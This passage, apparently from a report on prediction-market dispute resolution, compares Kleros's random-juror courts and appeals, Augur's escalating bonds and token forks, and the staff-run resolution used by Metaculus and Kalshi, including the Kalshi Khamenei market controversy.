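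Excluding everyone with a Polymarket account would remove most of the active voters. A narrower rule would exclude only those with a bet on the disputed market. Even this rule would affect nearly a fifth of disputes according to the Journal's figures and 72% according to Barron's, though it would often exclude only one or two voters in each. UMA would also have to subtract the excluded voters' tokens from the total used for the 65% threshold. Otherwise those voters would count as absent, and excluding several with large holdings could make a ruling impossible.

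Like a position limit, the rule would be hard to enforce without identity checks, because a determined manipulator could bet from a new wallet and vote from an old one, or pay a friend to place the bet. It would catch careless voters more easily, and it would still deter people who have built a public reputation under one name. It would also make an undisclosed bet clear grounds for removing someone from a pool.

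## Deciding a dispute by randomly drawn jurors with appeals

In UMA's system, a large token holder can vote in every dispute. Kleros instead draws a few token holders at random for each case, so nobody knows in advance whom to lobby or bribe. The losing side can then appeal to a larger panel. Kleros reports that its court has ruled on more than a thousand cases since 2018.

### How jurors get a seat and get paid

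*Kleros Long Paper v2.0.2* (Lesaege, George and Ast, 2021) describes a system of courts in which people who want to serve as jurors stake, or lock up, Kleros' token, PNK, in a court that suits their skills. The specialised courts branch off from a General Court, and anyone who stakes in one of them is also staked in the courts above it. A service that uses Kleros chooses the court and the size of the first panel in advance.

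For each dispute, the software draws staked tokens at random and gives each token's owner a seat. Someone with 5% of the stake has a 5% chance at each seat and gets two votes if drawn twice. This rule stops a holder from gaining extra votes by splitting tokens among several accounts. *Accord* (2026), a design for a similar court on the Solana blockchain, uses stake only for the draw and gives each juror an equal vote.

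Jurors read the evidence and the court's policy, then vote, and the option with the most votes wins. After any appeals, jurors in each round who voted against the final ruling lose part of their stake. The jurors in that round who voted for the final ruling share the lost tokens and the round's fees.

In January 2025, token holders approved an Oracle Court for prediction markets and other questions of fact. *KIP-72 Court Proposal on Ethereum*, by 0xAlex, set the fee at 0.02 ETH (Ethereum's currency) per juror and the minimum stake at 7,400 PNK, half of which is at risk on each vote. If two jurors vote "yes", one votes "no" and nobody appeals, the "no" juror loses 3,700 PNK. Each "yes" juror gains 1,850 PNK and 0.03 ETH, which is worth $90 if ETH trades at $3,000.

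Someone has to give jurors a reason to read the evidence, because, as *Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors* (2022) points out, they are anonymous and mostly don't care who wins. Lesaege and colleagues' solution is to make guessing unprofitable. Suppose careful jurors have an 80% chance of matching the final ruling and a coin toss has a 50% chance. In their model, someone who guesses on a panel with two careful jurors earns, on average,

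0.62 × fee − 0.38 × value of the tokens at risk

Guessing therefore loses money if the tokens at risk are worth more than about 1.6 times the fee. In the Oracle Court, this requires 3,700 PNK to be worth at least 0.033 ETH, so a fall in PNK's price weakens the deterrent. The penalty does not deter copying, because a juror who copies a careful colleague has the same 80% chance of winning without doing the work.

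Jurors can also vote "refuse to arbitrate". The Oracle Court's policy calls for this when no listed answer is valid, or when a question has several equally reasonable readings that lead to different answers. One example is a question about which party would win the Czech elections in a month when two elections were held and different parties won them. The policy also tells jurors to refuse questions that reward violence almost anyone could commit, such as whether a named politician will be alive on a certain date. But jurors who vote to refuse are paid only if that option wins, so a juror who finds a question ambiguous has to predict whether the others will too.

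### From Reality.eth to the court

Prediction markets usually reach Kleros through Reality.eth, a separate oracle that collects answers backed by bonds. Kleros' integration guide describes the steps.

1. The market posts a question, with a waiting period that is typically about a day.
2. Someone answers and posts a bond.
3. Anyone can give a different answer by posting at least twice the previous bond, which restarts the waiting period.
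4. If the period ends without a new answer, the last one becomes final.
5. Before then, anyone can pay for arbitration, which freezes the question and opens a case in Kleros.

The doubling makes a long dispute expensive. If the first bond is $10, the eleventh answer needs $10,240, so a rich trader could outbid someone who is right but has less money. Arbitration avoids this for a fixed fee, and Seer's *Raise a dispute* recommends it to users who find the next bond too high. With three jurors at the Oracle Court's rate, the fee would be 0.06 ETH, or $180. According to Reality.eth, the arbitrator should credit whoever paid the fee as the answerer unless the existing answer was correct, so someone who pays to correct a false answer can also collect the bonds posted on it.

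Kleros names Seer, Omen and Polkamarkets/Foreland as the prediction markets that use this system. But much of Kleros's work is unrelated to forecasting. Its court that decides which entries belong on public lists handled 235 disputes in 2025, according to Kleros (2026). UMA held more votes than that on Polymarket questions in March 2026 alone.

### What a larger panel changes

Each appeal panel has twice as many jurors as the previous one, plus one. The table shows the cost at the Oracle Court's rate and the chance that someone with 30% or 60% of the stake wins a majority of the seats, assuming each draw is independent.

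| Jurors | Majority with 30% of stake | Majority with 60% of stake | Fees for this round | Total fees so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 64.8% | 0.06 ETH | 0.06 ETH |
| 7 | 12.6% | 71.0% | 0.14 ETH | 0.20 ETH |
| 15 | 5.0% | 78.7% | 0.30 ETH | 0.50 ETH |
| 31 | 1.0% | 87.2% | 0.62 ETH | 1.12 ETH |

Appeals are therefore a good defence against an attacker with a minority of the stake, who has about a one in five chance of controlling the first panel but only a 1% chance of controlling the fourth. They also make bribery harder, because the attacker has to pay 16 jurors in the fourth round instead of two in the first.

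But appeals help whoever holds the majority. If the 60% belongs to an attacker, or to honest jurors who have misread the question in the same way, a larger panel is more likely than a smaller one to give the wrong answer.

Once a panel reaches a limit (31 jurors in the Oracle Court), a further appeal goes to the General Court. That court should be harder to dominate because it includes jurors from every specialised court. However, under its policy, jurors should uphold the earlier ruling if they lack the skills to judge the case and see no evidence of an attack. In a specialised case, jurors in the last appeal may therefore check for bribery without reconsidering the answer.

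Appeals are also slow. The Oracle Court allows 3.25 days for evidence, 6.75 for voting and 4.5 for filing an appeal. These add up to 14.5 days, the figure Seer gives for a dispute without an appeal. Four full rounds could take 58 days, while a disputed Polymarket question usually takes less than a week.

### Who pays for an appeal

A trader who is right may not be able to afford a larger panel, so Kleros lets outsiders contribute. In one common arrangement, each side must deposit the next panel's fees plus an extra stake. If only one side raises the full amount, it wins without another vote. If both sides do, the losing side pays the jurors, and its extra stake goes to the people who funded the winning side.

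Suppose the next panel has seven jurors, so the fees are 0.14 ETH. The extra stake might be 0.14 ETH for the side that won the last round and 0.28 ETH for the side that lost. Funders of the losing side risk 0.42 ETH in fees and stake to gain 0.14 ETH, so they need a 75% chance of overturning the ruling to break even. Funders of the winning side need only a 50% chance of keeping it.

An outsider will therefore pay for an appeal only when the error is fairly obvious. But a trader who would gain $10,000 from a reversal breaks even if the appeal has about an 11% chance of succeeding. As with UMA's bonds, the cost deters small traders far more than large ones.

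### Contested cases

One of Kleros' best-known cases, number 532, came from an Omen market on whether Joe Biden would win the 2020 US presidential election. Someone challenged the outcome in December 2020, and one side argued that nobody could know the final result when the market was due to resolve. Kleros reports that the ruling was "yes", which settled more than $2.5 million in payouts. Biden did become president, but that doesn't show whether the market should have waited to resolve.

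Case 302, from July 2020, concerned an Omen market on the number of COVID deaths in the United States. The two sides disagreed about which sources to trust. case302 (2020), an evidence file supporting "yes", accused the other side of relying on its sources' famous names. It also alleged that someone who had posted a 42 ETH bond for "no" had opened a second market on how the court would rule. If so, jurors could have made money by betting on the verdict and voting to match. Random selection makes it harder to buy votes before the draw, but it doesn't stop the chosen jurors from betting afterwards.

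The most serious accusation comes from case 1170, an insurance dispute. A customer bought cover on April 1, suffered a loss later that day and filed a claim on April 6. Avraham Eisenberg says in *The Kleros experiment has failed* that, several days after the claim, the insurer, Unslashed, published a policy with a 10-day waiting period. The parties disagreed over whether the policy applied and whether it had been available earlier.

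Eisenberg alleges that Clément Lesaege, a co-founder of Kleros and co-author of its long paper, controlled accounts that had more than 51% of the votes in several rounds. He also says these accounts had hundreds of ETH in the insurance pool, which would have given their owner a reason to reject claims. Eisenberg was involved in the case and admits he is biased. He says one of the accounts bought the blockchain name clesaege.eth, which suggests a link to Lesaege but does not prove who controlled all of them. In *Transparency report for $PNK*, a forum member who trusted Lesaege more than Eisenberg still asked for a public explanation.

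If the allegation is true, further appeals in the same court would have been a poor remedy, because they favour whoever holds most of the stake. The customer's best chance would have been to reach a higher court with more jurors.

In a related case, number 1213, jurors disagreed over whether a claimant had proved ownership of an account in time. Eisenberg reports that the claim succeeded after one of the disputed accounts changed its vote in a later round. The reversal therefore depended on a juror who had already voted, rather than on new jurors examining the evidence.

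### Whether appeals correct errors

Kleros's payment rules give jurors a good reason to disagree with a panel that is wrong. Suppose a juror on a panel of three expects the other two to vote "no". If the juror votes "yes" and the final ruling is "yes", the juror collects all three fees and both colleagues' lost tokens. Under the Oracle Court's rules, voting "yes" has the higher expected payoff if the final ruling has more than a 25% chance of being "yes". For a lone dissenter on a panel of seven, the threshold is 12.5%. Lesaege and colleagues call this the "lone voice of reason" effect.

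But this works only if someone pays for an appeal and a later panel gives the right answer. No later panel can vindicate a dissenter in the last round, so jurors in that round earn money only by matching the majority. These last-round jurors face the same incentive as UMA's voters, and jurors in earlier rounds try to predict their votes. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) similarly stresses that Kleros encourages jurors to think about each other's choices.

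Some evidence suggests that jurors do copy each other. *KIP-87*, a 2026 proposal on Kleros' forum, analysed disputes from the busiest court of 2025, where jurors decided whether entries belonged on public lists. Jurors in that court could see each vote as it was cast, and the proposal reports that they often seemed to follow earlier votes instead of judging independently. First panels therefore tended towards unanimity, which encouraged jurors on appeal to vote the same way.

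The proposal gives no figures, but even moderate copying could make appeals much less useful. Suppose 60% of jurors would find the right answer on their own. If a first panel of three got it wrong, an independent panel of seven would correct the error 71% of the time. If a third of the new jurors copied the earlier ruling, only 40% would vote for the right answer, and the panel would correct the error 29% of the time.

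*KIP-87* recommends a separate court with hidden votes, which would also make it possible to compare hidden and public voting. Hiding votes should reduce copying within a panel, but appeal jurors would still know how the previous panel ruled. The Oracle Court also uses public votes, because its designers wanted to avoid the delay of a disclosure stage.

None of this shows how often Kleros gets the answer wrong. *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (2020) noted that there was no empirical study of its error rate, so the idea that jurors converge on the truth was still a conjecture. The later evidence on copying doesn't establish the error rate either, because jurors can copy a correct answer as easily as a false one. A better test would give separate panels the same cases, with known answers, and tell only some panels about an earlier ruling.

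For now, an appeal seems likely to correct a ruling that came from an unlucky draw or a few bribed jurors, if someone pays for the appeal. It seems much less likely to correct a mistake that most jurors share.

### Kleros 2.0

Since November 2024, Kleros has been testing a new version of its court on Arbitrum, a network that makes Ethereum transactions cheaper. The main change is that courts can use interchangeable "dispute kits", with different rules for choosing jurors, counting votes and paying people. Kleros has also added a way to keep votes private and tested a dispute open only to jurors with a particular credential. The design includes a final vote of all PNK holders after repeated appeals, which could split the token into rival versions.

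Kleros' researchers are also working on penalties that put less of a juror's stake at risk when a case seems ambiguous. This would be fairer to honest jurors who disagree about a word such as "permanent", and might make them more willing to vote for an unpopular reading. But it would also reduce the penalty for careless votes in those cases. Version 2 was still unfinished in May 2026, when Kleros (2026) reported that developers had started to simplify its contracts.

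## Deciding a dispute by rising stakes and a split of the token

In UMA and Kleros, someone with enough of the staked tokens can win a dispute, and everyone else has to accept the ruling. Augur lets outvoted holders reject a ruling if the dispute grows large enough. Its token, REP, then splits into one version for each possible answer, and each holder chooses a version. Traders are supposed to abandon any version whose holders lied.

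*Augur* (Peterson, Krug and colleagues, 2019) sets out the rules for the second version of the system, which opened in July 2020 according to The Block's *Augur sets launch date for v2 of its decentralized prediction market* (2020). A split of the token, or fork, puts every other unresolved market on hold for up to 60 days. The rules are therefore designed to settle disputes before a fork, by making a false answer increasingly expensive to defend.

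### From the first report to a fork

A market's creator chooses a *designated reporter*, who has 24 hours after the market's end time to report the outcome. The creator also posts a bond in REP, which becomes the stake behind the report. If the designated reporter misses the deadline, anyone can report. The first person to do so receives the creator's bond as a stake on their answer and keeps it only if that answer becomes final.

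REP holders then have up to a day to challenge the report by staking tokens on a different answer, and up to a week in each later round. They can pool their tokens to meet the required bond. If they meet it, their answer replaces the current one and a new round begins. Otherwise, they get their tokens back. The current answer becomes final when a round ends without a successful challenge.

Let *A* be all the REP staked on the market so far and *S* the amount already staked on the challengers' answer. The bond they need is

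2*A* − 3*S*

After a successful challenge, the new answer has exactly twice as much REP staked on it as all the other answers combined. Suppose the designated reporter answers "yes", with 10 REP staked on that answer, and two groups then disagree over whether it is correct.

| Round | Challengers' answer | Bond | Total on "yes" | Total on "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First report | – | – | 10 | 0 |
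| 1 | "No" | 2 × 10 − 3 × 0 = 20 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | "Yes" | 2 × 30 − 3 × 10 = 30 | 40 | 20 |
| 3 | "No" | 2 × 60 − 3 × 20 = 60 | 40 | 80 |
| 4 | "Yes" | 2 × 120 − 3 × 40 = 120 | 160 | 80 |

If nobody successfully challenges it again, "yes" becomes final and the "no" side loses its 80 REP. Augur destroys a fifth of that and divides the other 64 REP among the people who staked 160 on "yes", a return of 40%. The return is the same however many rounds the dispute lasts. A challenger with no position in the market must therefore have a better than 71% chance of winning to expect a profit, slightly more than the 67% in the earlier UMA example.

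In the 2018 version of Peterson and colleagues' paper, Augur destroyed nothing and the return was 50%. The change makes it costly to stall a market by staking on both sides. Someone who did so in the example would have recovered all 240 REP under the old rules but would lose 16 under the new ones.

In a contest between two answers, the bond doubles every round from the third onwards. Once a bond reaches 0.02% of all REP, or 2,200 of the 11 million tokens, the next round doesn't start until the next weekly window, which gives honest holders time to raise money. A bond of 2.5%, or 275,000 REP, triggers a fork. Even if the first stake is the minimum of 0.35 REP, a dispute ends or causes a fork within 20 rounds.

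Rising stakes help honest challengers only if the right answer stays the same. Peterson and colleagues give the example of Serena, who creates a market and names her own website as its source. She reports one answer, then changes the website to show the other. Honest token holders challenge her report, and she changes the website back. However the market ends, some people who correctly reported what the website showed when they checked it will lose money. Peterson and colleagues propose publicising such markets so that reporters can agree to rule them invalid, but this requires someone to notice the trick first.

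Bets about Augur itself are another problem. If a market is on whether any designated reporter will miss a deadline, a reporter could buy "yes" shares cheaply and then miss a deadline on purpose, profiting if the winnings exceed the lost bond.

### Why a fork should deter lying

A fork creates a separate version of Augur, called a universe, for each possible answer, including "Invalid". REP holders have 60 days to move their tokens to one of these universes, and they can't reverse the move. Tokens already staked on an answer can go only to that answer's universe. The universe that receives the most REP wins, and its answer settles the disputed market. The period ends early if more than half of all REP moves to one universe.

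REP is valuable because holders who take part in reporting earn fees from Augur's markets. Peterson and colleagues expect traders to avoid a universe whose reporters have lied, so its REP would earn nothing and become worthless. Holders should therefore choose the universe they expect traders to trust, even if a rich attacker has chosen another. They can't wait to see which one traders prefer, because tokens they don't move are locked permanently.

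But a fork doesn't protect the money in the disputed market if an attacker moves more REP to the false universe than everyone else moves to the true one, because Augur then pays out on the false answer. Every other unresolved market also moves to the false universe, where the attacker may control later rulings. The attacker's only penalty is the lost value of the tokens, so to deter an attack, that loss has to exceed what the attacker could take.

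### How valuable the token has to be

Peterson and colleagues turn this into a condition. Let *I* be the open interest in Augur's own markets and *J* the open interest in outside markets that copy Augur's rulings. In the worst case, an attacker takes *I* + *J*. Let *P* be the price of REP, *M* the number of tokens, *S* now the share of all REP that honest holders move to the true universe, and *F* the price of REP in the false universe. The attacker must match the *SM* tokens that honest holders move, and loses *P* − *F* on each one, so the attack costs *SM*(*P* − *F*).

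Augur is secure if more than half of all REP moves to the true universe, because there are then too few other tokens for a false one to win. Otherwise, the total market value of REP must satisfy

*PM* > (*I* + *J*) × *P* / ((*P* − *F*) × *S*)

The table applies this to $10 million of open interest on Augur. The third row is an added illustration, and the others use the paper's assumptions.

| Assumptions | REP moved to the true universe | Open interest in copycat markets | Value that false REP keeps | REP's required market value |
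|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 standard | 20% | $5 million | None | $75 million |
| 2019 standard | 50% | $5 million | None | $30 million |
| 2019, but false REP keeps some value | 50% | $5 million | Half | $60 million |
| 2018 pessimistic case | 5% | $20 million | 5% | $630 million |

The standard requirement fell from 7.5 times open interest to three times because the second version assumes that more holders will take part. Under the 2018 rules, holders could still move their tokens after the fork, and those who did so within 60 days received a 5% bonus. The second version dropped the bonus, and holders who don't move their tokens lose them all. This is a much stronger incentive, but it doesn't affect holders who have lost their passwords or stopped following the project.

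In practice, Augur's second version aims for its token to have a market value of five times open interest. Augur adjusts its fees only once a week, so the margin covers sudden increases in betting between adjustments, such as during a popular sporting event.

The reporting fee starts at 1% of each payout. Every week, Augur multiplies the fee by the target value of REP divided by REP's actual value, keeping the fee between 0.01% and 33.3%. If the target is $50 million and REP is worth $25 million, the fee doubles to 2%. If neither figure changes, the fee rises to 4%, 8%, 16% and 32% over the next four weeks, then reaches the 33.3% limit in the week after.

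A higher fee can restore the balance by making REP more valuable to hold, or by driving traders away so there is less money to steal. Losing traders satisfies the formula too, but it removes the business that gives REP its value. The 2018 rules were gentler, limiting fee increases to a third from one week to the next.

### Whether the assumptions hold

We can reasonably expect traders to abandon a universe that recorded a false football score, but their choice is harder to predict when the question is ambiguous. Peterson and colleagues discuss a 2006 market on TradeSports, a centralized betting site, about whether North Korea would fire a missile that landed outside its airspace by the end of July. North Korea did so on July 5, and many US government sources confirmed it. But the contract required confirmation from the Department of Defense, which had not given it, so TradeSports ruled that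 the conditions had not been met.

On Augur, people who cared about the launch and people who cared about the wording could have ended up in different universes, each with REP that kept some value. Neither group would have been lying. But if REP backing a losing reading keeps its value, so can REP backing a dishonest reading that looks plausible, which makes the attack cheaper, as in the table's third row.

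Holders also have to guess what other holders will do. *Forking in effort-intensive Schelling game systems*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, models someone who cares about both the right answer and how many others join the same side. This person may accept a bad ruling rather than move to a better universe that few others join. UMA's token kept trading after the false ruling on the Ukraine mineral deal, which suggests that investors can tolerate a bad ruling. However, UMA's holders had no rival version of the token to choose.

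Outside markets can also copy Augur's rulings without paying for them. With no reporters to pay, they can charge lower fees than Augur, which reduces REP's value while increasing the amount an attacker could win. CoinGecko quotes an early reply from Augur's side that called this "the nature of public goods". Peterson and colleagues had seen no significant copying by 2019, but they concede that nobody can measure it reliably, so nobody can be certain that Augur meets its own condition. The incentive to copy would also grow if Augur became more successful.

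### The House market and deliberately invalid questions

Augur's first version opened in July 2018. Its largest market that autumn was titled "Which party will control the House after 2018 U.S. Midterm Election?" CoinDesk's *US Elections Push Augur's Total Ether Bets Over $2 Million* (2018) reported that the market held 3,517 ether, or nearly $727,000.

The wording allowed a dispute because "after" could mean either as a result of the election or soon after it. Democrats won the election, but Republicans still controlled the House for nearly two months after the vote because the new House did not meet until January 2019.

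Two other forecasting sites avoided the problem. The Iowa Electronic Markets, a university-run exchange, based payoffs on the make-up of the 116th Congress, the one voters were electing, according to its *2018 U.S. Congressional Control Winner-Takes-All Market*. In *Will Democrats win control of the US House of Representatives in 2018*, Metaculus asked whether Democrats would win at least 218 seats. If the result was still unclear, resolution could wait until the House elected its Speaker in January.

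A market's creator could also exploit ambiguity. In Augur's first version, an invalid market paid the same amount on every outcome, so each share in a two-outcome market paid half its full value. Reporters were supposed to rule a market invalid if nobody could know the outcome by its end time. A dishonest creator could therefore ask who would win Sunday's match but set the market to end on Saturday. Traders who read only the title might pay 95 cents a share for the favourite, while the creator bought the other side for 5 cents. When the market resolved as invalid, the creator would collect 50 cents per share, a profit of $450 on 1,000 shares.

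The creator of an invalid market would lose a "validity bond", but this was a weak deterrent. The latest version of *Augur* sets the minimum bond at 0.01 ether, or about $2 at the exchange rate in CoinDesk's report. The bond rises if more than 1% of recent markets are invalid, but it can at most double each week. Raising it for everyone would also penalise honest creators who made mistakes.

The Block's *Augur v2 introduces new features* (2019) reported that the second version was meant to stop people from profiting in this way. That version made "Invalid" a tradeable outcome, so the cheap side of a flawed question no longer paid half.

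### Decline and revival

The redesign did not bring traders back. In *REP Jumps 50% in a Week as Dev Gets Community Support*, Omelchenko blames unreliable interfaces, delays in synchronising with the blockchain and Ethereum's high transaction fees. By October 2025, Augur had no active markets, its old website no longer loaded properly, and REP had fallen more than 99% from its peak. None of these problems shows that the dispute system gave wrong answers, but few people will use a market that is slow and expensive to trade on, even if its oracle is accurate.

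Augur announced a restart in March 2025 after three and a half years of inactivity (Eric, 2025, *Fun fact*). The Lituus Foundation manages the revival and funds two teams (Augur, *The Minds Behind The Reboot*). One, Lituus Labs, is designing an oracle that other services could pay to settle their questions. The other, Dark Florist, is working on a "non-finalizing" oracle, which would leave rival answers standing instead of choosing one.

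Micah Zoltu, who co-wrote the white paper, organised an attack on Augur to trigger a fork. Nobody had ever done so, because triggering a fork is meant to lose money, and Zoltu wanted to see whether the process worked. He also wanted to reduce REP's owners to "the set of people who are actually paying attention". By October 24, 2025, supporters had contributed 200,000 REP, knowing they would lose it.

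The bond formula shows why that was roughly enough. Suppose the first report is true, with the minimum stake behind it, and the attackers make every odd-numbered challenge. By the nineteenth round they have staked about 183,500 REP. The honest side then needs a bond of just over 275,000 REP for the twentieth challenge, which triggers the fork. The attackers stake less than half of the total, and the honest side is willing to stake the rest for the 40% return.

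The attack went ahead in 2026, using a market about Artemis II, a NASA mission that carried astronauts towards the moon. Fortune reported that the mission returned to Earth that April. Augur's *Phase 1* describes an eight-week contest of rising stakes. The Defiant's *Augur Unveils Augur Lituus To Solve Prediction Markets’ Biggest Unanswered Question*, a syndicated article, reported that the fork was under way and that holders had two months to move their tokens. The contest and the fork together take about four months to settle one question.

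CoinGecko's *AUGUR Price Chart (REPV2_YES_1)* gives the best available indication of how many holders took part. It lists a supply of 6.546 million for the token, whose name suggests that it is the "yes" version of REP. That is about 60% of the original 11 million, though it probably includes a small number of new tokens paid to successful challengers. If "yes" was the true answer, participation passed the level at which a false universe cannot win.

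This is encouraging, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Holders had months of warning, and with no active markets, nobody could make much money from a false result. Artemis II was also a highly public event, whereas Polymarket's largest disputes involved unclear agreements. The test is better evidence of whether the software works and whether holders will take part than of whether they would resist a large bribe or agree on an ambiguous question. Even with so much notice, about 4.5 million tokens were not in the "yes" version, including those of the attackers and of anyone who had not moved theirs.

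CoinGecko valued all the "yes" tokens at $4.99 million. Augur's target is for its token to be worth five times open interest, so that value would protect about $1 million in bets. Protecting the $3.1 billion of open interest across prediction markets in October 2026 would require REP to be worth $15.5 billion. The $4.99 million figure is uncertain, because only $242 worth of the token had traded in the previous day, and a large buyer or seller would move the price sharply.

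The low price also makes sabotage affordable. At about 76 cents per token, 183,500 REP costs roughly $140,000. Someone willing to lose that much could freeze every unresolved market for up to 60 days, even if the true universe won. A rival exchange, or a trader who needed time to sell a losing position, might consider that worthwhile.

In January 2026, the Lituus Foundation published a white paper for a new oracle. According to The Defiant's *Augur Reveals Lituus Oracle Infra to Fight Market Manipulation Across DeFi*, the system would create new REP after a fork and auction it, so an attacker would have to buy control twice. But even buying every token twice at CoinGecko's valuation would cost only about $10 million, so the token would still have to be worth far more before the new design could protect more than a small part of the money in prediction markets.

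## Giving the decision to a named authority

Kalshi and Metaculus let their staff decide outcomes. Kalshi's employees look up the answer and decide, so a market usually settles within a day, whereas Augur needed about four months and a split of its token to settle one question about a moon mission. Forecasters and traders know whom to complain to about a wrong decision, but anyone who wants a particular ruling can also put pressure on the staff.

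### How Metaculus resolves a question

Only Metaculus's administrators can resolve a public question. People can resolve their own private questions, but points from those questions don't count towards their overall score, so nobody can build a reputation by ruling in their own favour.

A yes/no question on Metaculus can resolve as "yes", "no", "ambiguous" or "annulled". Metaculus uses "ambiguous" when the question was clear but the facts are not, perhaps because news reports conflict or a data source has disappeared, and "annulled" when the facts are clear but the question doesn't fit them. Until April 2023, it used "ambiguous" for both.

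Metaculus's baseline score compares a forecast with a 50% guess. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance for as long as the question is open gains about 70 points if it resolves "yes" and loses about 130 if it resolves "no". An ambiguous or annulled question gives no points. If the correct answer is "yes", a wrong ruling therefore lowers this forecaster's score by about 200 points, while an unnecessary annulment lowers it by about 70.

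Metaculus may also annul a question that could not realistically resolve to "no". For example, a question might ask whether a company has secretly done something, with no deadline for proof. If only a "yes" can be scored, forecasters get the best score by giving a very high probability, whatever they believe.

One flawed question was whether Facebook would add a feature explaining its news feed recommendations before 2026. The author didn't know that Facebook already had one when the question opened. Administrators resolved the question as ambiguous, but under the newer distinction, annulment would fit better because the facts were clear. Metaculus contrasts this with a hypothetical question about a nuclear detonation in a Japanese city by 2030. Everyone knows about the 1945 bombings, so administrators would read the question as about the next detonation. They are willing to fill a gap when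 all forecasters would have filled it the same way.

Annulment is fair to forecasters, but it leaves the question unanswered for people who wanted to know. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten was disappointed that a favourite 2025 question, about an AI Starbucks order, was annulled.

Metaculus avoids some disputes by rejecting questions that would be hard to judge. Its *Question writing and submission guidelines* exclude most questions that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve. They also recommend checking whether a clairvoyant could give a definite answer. The question "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" fails this test because it doesn't define such a goal or explain how to recognise one.

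Metaculus can appoint a Resolution Council of one or more people for questions it expects to be among the most important 1%. The members are named in the question, so forecasters know in advance who will judge the outcome.

Administrators can also reverse a resolution if it was wrong given the information available at the time. Someone who first complains about unclear wording after a question closes needs stronger evidence than someone who complained earlier. This discourages forecasters from looking for ambiguities only when they are about to lose.

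Strict reading also has a drawback. In a discussion of *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*, one participant wrote that Metaculus rulings fairly often differ from the common-sense answer because of a technicality.

Metaculus's approach seems to work well, but it has not faced the pressures Polymarket has. Its forecasters compete for scores, medals and shares of tournament prizes, and a single question rarely affects these much. A lack of threats and bribes there doesn't show how its administrators would respond to a trader with $1 million at stake.

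### Kalshi's sources and committee

Each Kalshi contract names its sources, such as a sports league, a government statistics office or a particular weather station. For cryptocurrency prices, Kalshi takes an index reading every second of the final minute, discards the highest and lowest fifth, and averages the rest (Shepstone 2026, *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)*). This should resist a last-second price push even better than Polymarket's 60-second average.

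Kalshi's staff apply the contract's rules to what the source reports. According to Kalshi's *Market Outcomes*, settlement takes from one hour to more than twelve hours after the market closes, depending mainly on when the data arrive. Traders can submit a "Request to Settle", but staff don't have to act on it.

Kalshi can refer a doubtful case to its Outcome Review Committee before paying out. Under Kalshi's January 2025 rulebook, the committee has three members, at least two of whom must be "public directors", meaning board members without close financial ties to the company. The committee has 24 hours to reach a final ruling, and members may not take part if they have an interest in the matter.

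The main limitation is that only Kalshi can start a review, so a trader who thinks the staff made a mistake cannot take the case to the committee. Shepstone found no independent appeal or formal arbitration.

If nobody can determine the outcome, Kalshi can pay both sides at the last traded price. This avoids the problem with refunds after contracts have changed hands. In the earlier example, Carl had paid 60 cents for "yes" and Ben 80 for the matching "no". At a last price of 60 cents, Carl gets 60 cents and Ben gets 40, which add up to the dollar in the pot. But Ben loses 40 cents on a question nobody could answer, and a trader who expects this fallback has a reason to move the last price in their favor.

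Kalshi used this rule for its Super Bowl market on Cardi B. Fortune (2026) reported that "yes" contracts paid 26 cents and "no" contracts 74. One trader complained to the CFTC, seeking $3,700 and alleging that Kalshi had violated the Commodity Exchange Act. Unlike an ordinary appeal, such a complaint requires the trader to show a legal violation, not just a bad ruling. That may be difficult because Kalshi's rules give the company sole discretion over ambiguities the rules don't address (Steptoe, *It's Not on the House*).

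Kalshi can also change a contract's terms during trading, including by replacing a source that has become unreliable. In an emergency, two managers can cancel a contract and return the money, or rewrite its terms, if the chief executive approves. Kalshi must notify the CFTC within 24 hours and publish a notice. *CFTC Emergency Rule Filing Regarding the Determination of Election Contracts* (2025) used these powers to amend contracts that Kalshi had already certified.

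### The market on Iran's supreme leader

In January 2026, Kalshi listed a market titled "Ali Khamenei out as Supreme Leader?" Under the rules quoted in The Event Horizon's *The Chaos Of Khamenei Prediction Markets*, if Khamenei left office solely because he died, the market would pay out at the last traded price before his death, rather than resolve to "yes" as the title alone implied. If Kalshi considered that price unfair, the Outcome Review Committee would set another.

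This clause changed what the price meant. Let *d* be the chance that Khamenei died in office before the deadline and *x* the chance that he left in some other way. If death pays the current price *c*, the fair price satisfies *c* = *dc* + *x*, so

*c* = *x* / (1 − *d*)

With a 20% chance of death and a 4% chance of another exit, "yes" was worth 5 cents, but a trader who relied on the title would have valued it at 24 cents.

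Khamenei was killed on February 28. Trading continued after the first reports of his death until Kalshi paused the market and applied the clause. Breen's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* puts the contract's trading volume at about $21.7 million, while 404 Media's *With Iran War, Kalshi and Polymarket Bet That the Depravity Economy Has* gives $54 million for the market. The larger figure may include contracts with other deadlines.

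Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, defended the decision on March 1. He pointed out that the clause had been in the published rules from the start and said the company designed such rules to stop people profiting from death. Kalshi also reimbursed all fees and net losses, which the rules did not require, and Mansour said, "No trader lost money on this market."

The table shows how this would work if the last price before the death had been 40 cents. The prices are illustrative and leave out fees.

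| Trader | Paid | Payout under the rules | Reimbursement | Payout if death had counted as "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought "yes" before the attack | 30 cents | 40 cents | None | $1 |
| Bought "yes" after the first reports | 90 cents | 40 cents | 50 cents | $1 |
| Bought "no" before the attack | 70 cents | 60 cents | 10 cents | Nothing |

Mansour's statement could therefore be true even though the first trader made 10 cents instead of 70. The reimbursements helped people who had bought at high prices or bet on "no", but did nothing for those who had bought "yes" early and expected a full payout. Some traders posted what they said were receipts for unreimbursed losses. A Kalshi employee replied that the company had paid the reimbursements as separate credits, which were easy to miss.

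The reference price also caused some confusion. The rule specified the last price before the death, but Michigan Public (2026) reported that Kalshi's messages to users referred to the last price before the death was *confirmed*. The price of "Yes" could have risen sharply between the death and its confirmation. A professional trader known as Domer argued that Kalshi should have paused trading sooner and cancelled every trade made between the attack and the pause.

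On March 2, Kalshi filed an amendment with the CFTC that put the death clause into its general rulebook. The amendment also lets Kalshi halt trading in a contract when it reasonably believes that the contract's main subject has died or is about to die. Kalshi said the amendment clarified existing practice.

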